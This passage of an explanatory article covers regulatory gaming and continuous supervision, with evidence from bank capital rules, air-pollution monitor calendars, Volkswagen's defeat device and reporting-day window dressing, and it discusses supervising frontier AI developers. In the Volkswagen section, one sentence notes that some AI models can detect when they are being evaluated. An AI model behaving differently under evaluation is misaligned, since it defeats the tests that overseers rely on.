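# Regulatory Gaming in Fast-Moving Industries and Continuous Supervision as a Response

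## What are regulatory gaming and continuous supervision?

Regulatory gaming means meeting the letter of a rule, or the measure that officials use to check it, in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. It is common where officials cannot easily see the thing they want to limit, as in banking and pollution control. Continuous supervision is one response. Officials watch a firm all the time, can demand unpublished information, and have discretion to act on what they find. Both ideas have a long history in banking, where the 364-day credit line, a product of the 1990s, is one of the simplest examples of gaming.

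### The 364-day credit line

A credit line is a bank's promise to lend a company up to a fixed sum whenever the company asks, for a fixed period. The company pays a small fee on any unused amount. The promise is risky for the bank even before the company borrows, because the company may draw on the line just when it has lost its other sources of money. Regulators therefore want banks to hold some capital against unused lines. Capital is money from shareholders, plus some similar funds, that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything.

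The first common capital standard for international banks, better known as Basel I, was the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), on which central banks and supervisors from twelve countries agreed. It set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, after an adjustment for the risk of each asset. An unused line with an original term of more than one year counted at 50% of its face value. A line of a year or less counted at zero, and so did any line that the bank could cancel unconditionally at any time. Lending to private companies carried the full risk weight of 100%. For a two-year line of $100 million to an ordinary company, the sum ran:

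$100 million × 50% × 100% × 8% = $4 million

If the same line expires after 364 days, the 50% becomes zero and the bank needs no capital for it. The Committee said it drew the boundary there because longer maturity was "serving broadly as a proxy for higher risk facilities" and shorter lines generally carried too little risk to be worth counting.

Banks responded to the standard by issuing more 364-day credit lines. *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used a commercial database of business loans made between 1987 and 2007. The sample held only 36 of these lines from before the standard took full effect in the United States in 1993, but they became common soon afterwards. Among companies whose last line before the change had run for two years, 17.4% of later lines ran for one year and 17.6% ran for two.

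Banks made the short lines attractive by cutting the fee on the unused part by roughly three to five hundredths of a percentage point relative to longer lines. To check whether short-term credit had become cheaper in general, Plosser and Santos ran the same comparison on lines of one to two years and on ordinary short-term loans, neither of which qualified for the exemption, and found no such fall. They estimate that banks gave up at least five cents of income for every dollar of capital they avoided holding.

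The Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), calls the episode a classic example of regulatory arbitrage, the exploiting of differences in how rules treat similar things. He presumes that the zero was based on past experience with lines ranging from very short to just under a year. Once banks concentrated their lines at the long end of that range, the typical exempt line was riskier than the ones that had justified the exemption. He does not estimate the extra risk. A bank that can end its commitment after 364 days does carry less risk than one that has promised its money for five years, but how much less depends on whether it would really end it. Treasury & Risk's *A Little Basel Changes the Taste* (2005), a trade-press article, described banks selling the lines as loss leaders to win large customers, and corporate treasurers depending on them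 as standby credit, so it seems unlikely that either side expected the relationship to end within the year. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Implications of an Early Extension of a 364-day Credit Facility* (2024) described lenders increasingly offering 364-day lines with an option to extend for up to another 364 days, though the bank could refuse the extension.

Regulators have been revising their rules to address the product for most of its life. Basel II, which the Committee finalised in 2004, counted most short lines at 20% under its standard method. Plosser and Santos found that new 364-day lines fell sharply from about that time, although US regulators did not approve the new rules until late 2007. The final Basel 3 standards remove the one-year boundary, and lines on both sides of it count at 40%, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Implementing Basel 3 final* (2026). Lines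 that the bank can cancel at will rise from zero to only 10%, so a gap remains between those lines and others. Tarullo reports, only as hearsay, that some banks now write lines that are formally "uncommitted" while quietly assuring customers that the money will be there. Banks do not formally report uncommitted lines to regulators, so officials would need some presence inside the bank to spot the practice.

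### What counts as gaming

A bank games the rule when it reduces its capital but keeps the risk, for instance through a 364-day line that both sides expect to renew every year for a decade. A bank that holds its $4 million against a two-year line is complying with the rule. So is a bank that finds the capital too expensive and makes fewer long commitments, because it has reduced its exposure along with its capital. Suppose a manufacturer needs cover for nine months while it sells a factory, and its bank steers it from a two-year line to a 364-day one. The bank has lawfully avoided a charge and nobody is worse off, since the need for the money does end within the year.

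Fraud involves deception. A bank that records a two-year contract as a 364-day one lies about its length, whereas the bank with the endlessly renewed line reports every contract date truthfully. Gaming can also be unlawful, and the two overlap when a factory tampers with its own pollution monitor to get around a limit. The "uncommitted" line with a private assurance is harder to classify because the answer depends on how firm the assurance was, and the parties have good reason not to write that down.

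Firms can also defeat a rule's purpose without trying to. Tarullo points out that the risk weight for a class of loans assumes that banks check their borrowers competently, so a bank with careless loan officers holds too little capital for the loans it has made. A flawed risk model has the same effect. Gaming normally implies a choice, so the word doesn't quite fit these cases, but an official who sees only the reported capital ratio cannot tell a careless bank from one that is gaming the rule, or either of them from a sound one.

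### Surrogate measures

All of these cases depend on a gap between the harm or risk a regulator wants to limit and the surrogate measure its rule uses. A surrogate measure is an observable quantity that stands in for something the rule cannot measure directly. Tarullo explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency can measure a plant's air emissions and compare them with the legal limit, but the Federal Reserve could not enforce a rule that banks run no more than a 1% risk of failure, because nobody can observe that risk. Bank rules therefore set requirements that officials can check, such as a minimum amount of capital or of assets that the bank can quickly turn into cash. The rules for credit lines use one surrogate within another. The length of the contract stands in for the risk that the company will draw the money and fail to repay it, and the capital ratio stands in for the risk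 that the bank will fail.

Officials rely on surrogates even for many harms they could measure directly, because measuring them all the time costs too much. For example, an agency that samples air pollution only on certain days has to infer the level on the other days, so its sample is a surrogate for the whole year.

In its 1988 text, the Basel Committee conceded that its risk weights involved "some broad-brush judgements" and warned that capital ratios on their own can mislead about a bank's strength. It allowed only five weights to keep the framework simple. With so few categories, a tiny change in a contract could produce a large change in the capital requirement, and Plosser and Santos conclude that such jumps between similar products encourage banks to optimise against the rule.

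The leverage ratio, a cruder measure that regulators use as a backstop, avoids the jumps by requiring the same capital against every asset whatever its risk. A bank therefore cannot game it by relabelling a loan as safer. But the ratio requires as much capital for a short-term government bill as for an unsecured loan to two people starting a business in a garage (the example is Tarullo's). A bank under that rule alone could swap the bill for the loan without needing more capital.

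### Two ways of checking

Periodic inspection is a check at fixed or occasional times, such as an annual audit, a test of a new car model before a regulator approves it for sale, or air sampling on a published schedule. This is enough for many purposes. Tarullo mentions workplace-safety inspectors and the municipal inspectors who enforce building codes, and a fire exit that is there on the day of the visit will probably be there the next week. Periodic inspection is also fairly cheap, and firms know what officials expect of them.

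Such an inspector, visiting a bank with many 364-day credit lines, would check the contracts, confirm that each line runs for less than a year, and correctly conclude that the capital charge is zero. Monthly visits would produce the same correct conclusion. The inspector would learn more by asking how many of the lines the bank renewed last year, or what its sales staff tell customers about renewal, but the inspector's job is to apply the rule, and the rule requires neither question.

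Continuous supervision is ongoing oversight by officials who can question companies at any time and have discretion to act on the answers. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (2025), written by Peter Wills for the research organisation GovAI, describes two elements of supervision. The first is the power to gather non-public information without first opening a formal investigation. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data. The second is discretion over when and how to intervene. Supervisors might offer informal advice, require a change in the business, delay a product or move to formal enforcement. The elements depend on each other because supervisors must use discretion to decide what information to request, and what they learn is of little use if they cannot act on it.

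The law limits this discretion, and in banking those limits have changed considerably. Under the National Banking Act of 1863, Tarullo recounts, federal examiners could press a bank to give up an imprudent practice. If it refused, their only legal remedy was to close it, which they could do only if it had also broken the statute. Congress let regulators order banks to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and fine them in 1978. Most of what supervisors tell banks is still not legally binding, though banks usually act on it.

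Tarullo also proposes that where capital rules exist, supervisors should stop banks from subverting them but should not quietly set stricter ones, because legislators and agencies have already struck a balance between more lending and fewer bank failures in writing the rules. So a supervisor could object to short lines that a bank treats as permanent, but could not demand capital against every short line just because the zero requirement seemed too generous. Wills is also wary of discretion. The longer article behind his post, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), reserves supervision for cases where no other form of regulation would achieve the aim, supervision could, and the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials so much latitude.

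Continuous supervision depends, first, on how often officials receive information. Officials could hold both of Wills's powers and still visit a firm only once every two years. Some regulators hear from a firm only when it wants approval for a new product. Others receive annual or quarterly reports, or weekly or daily figures, and the most frequent information comes from automated feeds that computers scan as the data arrive. These feeds are not always the most thorough check, because they need data in a standard format and will not include a private assurance to a customer. Supervisors therefore combine routine figures with unscheduled questions and occasional deep examinations.

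The second addition is a dedicated team whose staff stay with one firm long enough to know its systems, people and habits. US banking agencies have created such teams for the larger banks, and Tarullo describes frequent contact between them and bank officials on matters that no statute or regulation explicitly addresses. These teams can work from outside the firm, and British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, where much of what can go wrong is physical. However, an official who is in the plant every day but is only allowed to fill in a checklist is carrying out frequent inspections, not continuous supervision.

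Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Wills compares them with firms in industries such as nuclear power and aviation because those firms also know more than the government about complex technology that keeps changing and can do serious harm when it fails.

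## Why do firms game rules, and why more in fast-changing industries?

Complying with a rule usually costs money, so firms in every industry have some reason to look for a cheaper way to satisfy it, but gaming is a bigger problem in some industries than in others. Banking is unusually exposed because officials cannot observe the risk they want to limit, outsiders cannot tell how good a bank's assets are, and a bank can quickly move its money into a new line of business. The problem gets worse when a firm calculates the measure regulators judge it by, as many of the largest banks have done since 2007.

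### When a measure comes under pressure

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart, in *Goodhart's law* (2018), recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. The oil shock and the property bust of those years could explain why the measures became less accurate in general, but not why the targeted ones did worst.

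At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart described it with a law: a statistical pattern that has held in the past "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Others took it seriously, and most now quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the name for cases where people rely on a metric so heavily that pushing it further is useless or harmful. On that reading, a measure can work well for years before it fails.

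The Lucas critique, named after the American economist Robert Lucas, gives the reasoning that Goodhart's joke lacked. A statistical model of an economy describes how people behaved in response to the old policy. A new policy will change their behavior, so the model's forecast will be wrong.

A bank's estimates of its borrowers' chances of default may become less reliable once a regulator uses them to set the bank's capital requirement. Suppose a bank's estimates have been accurate for ten years. The bank made them to price its loans, so an error in either direction cost it money. Under the new rule, a low estimate also lets the bank hold less capital, an incentive it didn't have when it built its ten-year record. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) raises this objection to Basel II, which let banks use their own estimates in this way.

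Goodhart considers his law slightly broader than the Lucas critique because it also covers the behavior of officials. Authorities that set a target often want to show that firms are meeting it, so they may tolerate manipulation they have noticed.

### Neglecting what nobody measures

A firm can also defeat the purpose of a rule while reporting honestly, by shifting its effort towards whatever the regulator measures. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard model of this, in which a principal, such as an employer, wants an agent to do two jobs but can measure only one. For example, if a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, they spend more time on test practice and less on whatever the test leaves out.

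Let B₁ be the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured job, and B₂ the value of a little more on the other. Let s be the effort that the agent withdraws from the second job for each unit added to the first. In the simplest version of the model, the best reward for measured performance depends on

B₁ − (s × B₂)

with a further reduction if the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk. Suppose an extra hour of test practice is worth 10 to the school, an extra hour of everything else is worth 15, and each hour of practice takes 48 minutes from everything else. The sum is 10 − (0.8 × 15) = −2, so any bonus for test scores does more harm than good. The school should pay a fixed salary even though it has a perfectly good test and teachers who would respond to the bonus. The model therefore explains why employers so often pay fixed wages when they could measure output.

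A regulator can't pay a bank a fixed salary, but it can similarly choose how much weight to place on a single number. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) applies this idea to what loan officers know about their borrowers. Some of this is "soft" information, which nobody outside the bank can verify. For example, an officer might know that a company's best manager is about to leave. If the bank's estimate of default risk determines how much capital it must hold, recording the bad news is expensive, and a supervisor is unlikely to notice that it is missing.

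The agent in the model does some of the unmeasured job without any reward, and banks likewise check their borrowers because they want their money back. However, shareholders can lose only what they invested, and Tarullo points out that the failure of a large bank can cost society far more than that. Banks are therefore less careful than the public would want.

### Slow rules and competitive pressure

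In a 1977 passage that Behn and his co-authors quote, the economist Edward Kane described regulation as a process in which "bureaucratic controls and market adaptation chase each other round and round". In Kane's "regulatory dialectic", officials write a rule, firms find a way round it, officials rewrite the rule, and firms adapt again.

Firms usually move faster than regulators. A bank can change a contract as soon as its lawyers approve the new wording. A regulator has to notice the change, work out whether it is harmful, consult the industry and draft a new rule. The Basel Committee also needs agreement among 27 member jurisdictions. Germany let banks use their own models to calculate capital requirements from 2007. The Committee agreed its main corrections in 2017, including a minimum value for default estimates and a limit on how far the models could reduce a bank's capital requirement.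 Behn and colleagues reported in 2021 that major jurisdictions had not yet implemented them.

Where products change every year or two, a regulator that takes ten years or more to make a correction may finish after firms have moved on to something else. The same delay would matter less in an industry whose products last forty years.

A firm that doesn't game a rule can lose business to competitors that do. Suppose two banks want to lend to the same company. The first reports the risk accurately and must hold $6 of capital for every $100 it lends, while the second understates the risk and needs only $2. If shareholders expect to earn eight percentage points more than the bank's depositors and other lenders, the extra $4 costs the first bank 32 cents a year. The second bank can therefore charge about a third of a percentage point less and make the same profit. After losing a few customers this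 way, the first bank's managers have a strong reason to lower their own risk estimates. Banks likewise passed on part of their savings from 364-day credit lines through lower fees.

This can happen even if everyone is honest. Banks will make different mistakes about the same borrower, and the most optimistic bank will tend to win the loan by offering the best terms. It then accumulates borrowers whose risk it has underestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Behn and colleagues accept that it may explain part of what they found in Germany.

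### Banks that calculate their own requirements

Under the approach the German study examined, a bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a capital requirement. The approach needed expensive systems, so only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the sample adopted it. These were the largest banks, and they made about half of the loans.

Supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio of loans before the bank could use them to set capital, which spread the change over several years. During that time a company might have loans from two of the 45 banks, one in a portfolio that had switched and the other in a portfolio awaiting approval. Both banks had to report the company's chance of default, but only the first bank's estimate affected its capital. Behn and his co-authors compared such pairs from 2008 to 2012, using the German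 central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not, for the same company in the same year. For a medium-risk borrower, that reduced the capital requirement by roughly an eighth to a sixth. These loans were no safer. Across all 45 banks, average default rates were 2.1% to 3.0% a year for loans under the new system, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% for loans that had not yet moved to it.

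The understatement was largest where it saved the most capital. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in a low estimate reduces the requirement more than the same cut in a high one. When the researchers sorted the loans under the new system into four equal groups by reported risk, they found this pattern:

| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, on reported risk | The same, on actual defaults |
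|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| About 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| About 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above about 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the banks had used actual defaults throughout, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they needed for the unsecured part of these loans. Banks with thinner capital also reported lower risk than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year.

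Surprise at the financial crisis doesn't explain the low estimates well, because the same 45 banks estimated defaults about right in 2008, and slightly too high afterwards, in the portfolios that had not yet switched. Poor modelling doesn't fit well either, because the approved models were better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default, even though they set the overall level of defaults too low.

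It is harder to show that the banks knew. They charged more interest on the loans with lower reported risk, an average of 8.8% against 7.9%, which suggests that somebody at the banks understood the danger, though the researchers don't allege fraud. The register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers had to infer them from repayment patterns and company accounts, which they could do for only 11,759 yearly loan observations.

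Banks also understated defaults where supervisors were least likely to notice, on new loans. They understated defaults more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010, and loans outside the new system showed no such difference. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio switched to the new system, which would have attracted attention.

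The study also gives some support to the argument about competition. After the reform, the 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the smaller banks stayed out due to the expense, not because they had scruples. Regulators had also deliberately set slightly lower requirements for banks that adopted the models, to compensate them for the cost. Still, cheaper capital seems to have won business, and a bank could make its capital cheaper by understating its risks.

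In a syndicated loan, several banks jointly lend a large sum to one borrower, and US regulators collect each bank's own estimate of the risk. Plosser and Santos (2014) used these reports to measure how far each bank's estimate lay from the median for the same loan. Their data came from fifteen banks between 2010 and 2013 and covered 14,870 credits to 7,569 borrowers.

Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The gap in estimated default probability between a weakly and a strongly capitalised bank could reach one percentage point, enough to raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by up to a third. The pattern remained after controlling for each bank's permanent characteristics, such as a boldness that might lead it both to hold little capital and to see little risk. A bank's estimates therefore tended to fall when its own capital did. The effect was concentrated in loans to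 privately held companies, where there is less public information to check the bank's estimates against.

A bank whose estimate is below the median may be the one that is right. Banks also disagree for innocent reasons. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) links some of the variation in such estimates to differences in banks' credit models and access to private information, as well as to their incentives. A Federal Reserve Board analysis of nine banks found large differences in default estimates, but only a few banks differed from the median consistently in one direction. The American evidence therefore shows that capital pressure affects banks' reports, but it is less useful for measuring how far those reports are from the truth.

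Trading is easier to check because losses show up within days. Banks report a figure called value-at-risk, usually the daily loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that reports accurately should average about 0.63 "exceptions" a quarter, or days with a larger loss than the reported figure. This is true even if the bank trades recklessly, because it should then report a larger figure.

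*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the expected number. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. The study compares each bank with itself and removes shocks that hit all banks at once, so neither a permanently bad model nor a general market crash would produce this result.

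They also used a threshold in the rules. Regulators count a bank's exceptions over the past year, and five or more bring closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank with four has a lot to lose from one more, while a bank that has just crossed the threshold has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold went on to have almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Those above probably had somewhat worse models, but that hardly seems enough to explain such a large difference.

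A bank can lower its value-at-risk through technical choices that are each defensible, such as how much weight to give recent market swings. Begley and his co-authors found that reported risk followed past volatility less closely when banks were short of capital, which suggests that the banks used this freedom. In a well-known case from 2012, JPMorgan adopted a new model that produced a lower figure. *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting* found that banks also reported lower risk on their loans when their trading was riskier, especially if they were close to their capital limits.

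### Is avoidance always bad?

Avoidance sometimes reveals that a rule is badly designed. The first Basel standard required the same capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to a shaky one. Critics soon pointed out that this encouraged banks to choose the riskier loan, which paid more interest. The Committee responded by making its rules more sensitive to risk. Getting round a rule may also help customers. The extra lending in Germany probably benefited some borrowers, though Behn and his co-authors do not say whether the gain outweighed the danger.

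But firms avoid good rules as well as bad ones if the rules are expensive enough, so avoidance alone shows only that a rule costs money. Avoidance also can't signal that a rule is mistaken unless somebody sees it. Tarullo notes that the public couldn't see the shift to 364-day credit lines, and that two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and reported it. A bank that quietly lowers its default estimates sends no signal until the loans go bad. Banks that think a rule is mistaken can argue against it openly, and they have lobbies that do so.

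A second objection is that this account is too cynical, because many firms do more than narrow self-interest requires. Some data support this. From 2002 to 2006 the banks in the trading study had only 0.09 exceptions a quarter, a seventh of the expected rate, so they were reporting more risk than they turned out to face. In Germany, loans from the best-capitalised banks defaulted less often than those banks had predicted. Calm markets and fear of penalties may explain some of this caution, but professional standards may also have contributed.

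Banks were cautious when it was easy to be. But between 2007 and 2009, when they were desperate for capital and regulators most needed accurate figures, exceptions rose to 1.52 a quarter, nearly two and a half times the expected rate. Market volatility caused much of that rise, but Begley and colleagues found that the link between low capital and underreporting was also stronger when the financial system was under stress. Even a regulator who believes that most banks are honest in most years therefore has good reason not to rely on their figures in a crisis.

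### Which industries are most exposed

The three banking studies did not compare banks with firms in slower-changing industries, so the claim that firms game rules more in some industries rests on reasoning about how those industries work. Tarullo identifies three features of banking that make surrogate measures unreliable, and each looks different in an industry that changes slowly.

Officials can observe a power station's emissions but not a bank's risk of failure. If an instrument in the chimney runs all the time, the station has to cut its emissions or tamper with the equipment, and tampering is much riskier than rewording a contract. Slow industries can have unobservable targets too. Nuclear regulators can't directly measure the chance of a serious accident, so they also depend on surrogates. But a reactor changes little from one decade to the next, so what engineers have learned about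 its pumps and valves mostly stays true. Bank regulators set risk weights from the past performance of each type of asset, and banks can change what they classify as that type. An unobservable target makes gaming possible in both industries, but officials in the slower one have longer to find out where their surrogate fails.

Banks are also opaque. An investor can learn from the accounts that a bank has lent heavily against commercial property, but not how carefully it chose the borrowers or what the buildings are worth now. A bad loan can take longer to detect than a bad product in most other industries, because the borrower may keep up the payments until the next recession. Before 2008, for instance, capital rules treated certain mortgage-backed securities as very safe because they had top credit ratings and a guarantee from a specialist insurer. When house prices fell, mortgages inside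 the securities defaulted and some of the insurers could not pay.

A building can hide its faults for as long as a bank can. A builder who leaves some of the steel out of a concrete column may go undetected for thirty years. However, an inspector can check the steel before the builder pours the concrete, and it will stay in place afterwards. A bank makes new loans every day and the value of its old ones keeps changing, so a single inspection is not enough. Opacity is therefore a more lasting problem in a fast-changing industry, even if a slow one hides just as much.

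The third feature is how quickly a firm can move its resources, and it is probably the one that best separates fast industries from slow ones. Money is the main input to everything a bank sells, and the bank can switch it from one kind of lending to another without retooling. If a pollution rule accidentally favoured one type of furnace, a steelmaker would need years to build it, and officials would see the construction and might close the gap before the furnace had paid for itself. A bank that finds a similar gap can exploit it this quarter and move its money out when the rule changes, so it risks very little by trying.

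In the studies, gaming also depends on how much control a firm has over its own measure. In Germany, some banks estimated only the chance of default, while others also estimated how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. Capital requirements matched actual losses less well at the banks with more to estimate. A slow-moving industry could have the same weakness if its regulator let firms measure their own compliance, and a bank has less room to game a rule that leaves it nothing to estimate. The payoff also matters, since the same bank reported less accurately when its capital was low. To judge where gaming is likely, a regulator would therefore need to know how much a firm currently stands to gain from reporting a better number, which can change from one quarter to the next.

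## What do firms do when they can predict the inspection?

Firms that can predict an inspection can comply during it and save money the rest of the time. This is hard to detect because inspections often provide the only measurements available. In three cases, there was a second set of measurements: satellite readings from around American air monitors, readings from portable instruments in Volkswagen cars, and daily records of what banks borrowed.

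### Air monitors that run one day in six

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of fine particles in outdoor air. Most monitors of these particles draw air through a filter that someone must take to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and $21,000 if it ran every sixth day, and it let many sites run every sixth day. At the end of each year, it publishes a calendar of all the next year's monitoring dates.

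Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) uses satellite data to examine air pollution on the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. NASA's Terra satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and records how much sunlight the particles in the air block, in squares ten kilometres wide. Zou matched readings from 2001 to 2013 to 1,193 sites on the six-day schedule. Because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn, weekend traffic can't explain a difference between monitored and unmonitored days, and there is no obvious reason for the weather to follow the EPA's schedule.

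The air was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days, roughly the difference between a weekday and a weekend. Pollution was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth.

Zou then looked at places where nobody had a reason to game the calendar. There was no six-day pattern around sites that sampled every day. Most of the more than 800 monitors of hazardous pollutants did follow the six-day calendar, but there was no pattern around them either, because no legal limit applied to their readings. The most convincing check used 490 sites that the authorities retired. The calendar is national, so Zou could tell which days would have been monitoring days after a site closed. The gap around these sites was 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed.

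The gap between monitored and unmonitored days disappeared because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored, while the other days hardly changed. Somebody had therefore been reducing pollution on monitored days rather than moving dirty work to unmonitored ones, and the level on unmonitored days was the normal one.

They did it mostly when a county was at risk of exceeding the annual standard of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. The gap was more than 7% when the county's average reading in the previous month had been above that standard, and there was no gap when the previous month had been clean. If ground readings moved in proportion, a 7% gap would take about one microgram off a reading at the limit, which would help a county that is slightly over it.

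When a county breaks the standard, new factories there must install the cleanest available equipment whatever the price, and the federal government can block highway money. Local officials therefore have a motive to keep readings low, and they see the monitoring results before any factory does. Zou examined 6,232 air-quality warnings from 2004 to 2013, in which local agencies asked residents to drive less and use less energy. Agencies were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. The warnings are lawful and probably good for people's lungs, so only their timing counts as gaming.

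The evidence about who was responsible is weaker than the evidence that it happened. Zou estimates that the calendar influenced only about 100 of the warnings, too few to explain a national gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which run at about 60% of capacity and can easily shift production by a day, unlike coal power plants, which run around the clock. This pattern is consistent with factories joining in, but Zou has no direct record of a factory doing so.

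More frequent checks seem to have helped. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Zou found a response at three-day sites far from any daily monitor. Continuous automated instruments would leave no unmonitored days, but on the trend Zou observed, the fine-particle network would not be fully continuous until 2035.

### Volkswagen's test mode

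A firm that can't predict the date of a test may still recognise the test when it starts. Regulators in the United States and Europe relied on a laboratory test to approve new cars, in which the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected this procedure. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. If these matched the test, the car ran its full pollution controls. On the road it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Running the full controls on the road would have worn out some parts sooner and, in some models, used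 more of a cleaning fluid that owners would have had to top up.

More frequent laboratory tests would not have helped, since the cars would have passed every one. Tests of AI models have a similar weakness, because some models can now detect when they are being evaluated. The discovery came from outside the approval system, after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid a team at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments attached. The group expected the American versions to be cleaner than the European ones and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In 2014 the team reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, was mostly within it. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the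 state's air regulator.

The Board and the EPA asked for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. The Board tested repaired cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much on the road. It also changed the laboratory test to repeat one part of the standard sequence, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the test went on. The two agencies then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the difference between laboratory and road emissions. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to installing software to cheat the test, which turned out to be in about 11 million cars worldwide.

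The instruments revealed the problem, but Volkswagen's admission came sixteen months after the university's report. The refusal to approve new cars probably ended the delay, because Volkswagen could answer questions indefinitely with little harm to its business but couldn't sell a 2016 diesel without a certificate.

Europe had banned such software, known as a defeat device, in 2007. The European Commission's research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars were emitting two to four times the nitrogen oxide limit on the road, and officials began work on a road test that year. The scandal made it much harder for the industry to resist the test. From September 2017, new car types had to pass a road test with portable instruments, in traffic and weather that the manufacturer didn't fully control. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

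A road test is harder to recognise than a laboratory one, but it is still an occasional test with rules about which trips count. If it excludes very cold days or hard acceleration, an engineer can relax the emissions controls in those conditions without affecting the result. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, therefore calls for road tests in normal driving with as few restrictions as possible. It also widens the old ban to cover any device or strategy that makes a non-compliant vehicle appear compliant.

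Euro 7's larger change is to put a monitor in every car, under technical rules set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1707* (2025). Sensors continuously estimate nitrogen oxides as the car drives, and for particles the system checks that the filter is intact. If emissions are too high, the car warns the driver, and if the driver ignores the warning for long enough, the system restricts the car's use until it is repaired. The car also sends data over the air, selected at random by a mathematical function so that the sample reflects how that type of car generally behaves. According to Origo's *Komoly felügyeletet kapnak az új autók, véget érhet az emissziós trükközés* (2026), a Hungarian news report, this should also expose owners who remove their particle filters, a common practice in Hungary.

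Manufacturers still have considerable control over the monitor. They install it, and they may send its data through their own infrastructure. Inspectors also exclude a car from some tests of vehicles already in use if its monitor has flagged a fault, because they assume it is awaiting repair. A manufacturer could keep some dirty cars out of the sample by making the monitor flag faults very readily, but this would also irritate buyers, which limits the temptation.

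Euro 7 has only just begun to apply. Libnanews' *Euro 7* gives 29 November 2026 as the date for new types of cars and vans, 29 November 2027 for all new cars and vans, and 29 May 2028 for new types of heavy vehicles. Realitatea Financiară's *Norma Euro 7 intră în vigoare*, a Romanian report, says small manufacturers have until 1 July 2030 and that the limits on exhaust gases stay at their Euro 6 levels. The EU has therefore changed its checks on these gases much more than its limits on them. The Commission adopted the technical rules in July 2025 but left the arrangements for passing anonymous data from manufacturers to authorities for later. Cars approved before the November 2026 deadline can stay on sale for another year, so nobody can yet say whether the monitors reduce pollution.

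### Balance sheets on reporting day

Banks know in advance when they will be tested, because many rules apply to the balance sheet on the last day of a quarter or year. The leverage ratio counts every asset, so a bank can improve it by shrinking its balance sheet for one night.

A bank can shrink its balance sheet most easily in the repo market, where it sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, often the next day. This is in effect a short loan with the securities as collateral. A bank that borrows this way to make other short loans can let both the borrowing and the lending expire on 30 June and start them again on 1 July, a practice accountants call window dressing.

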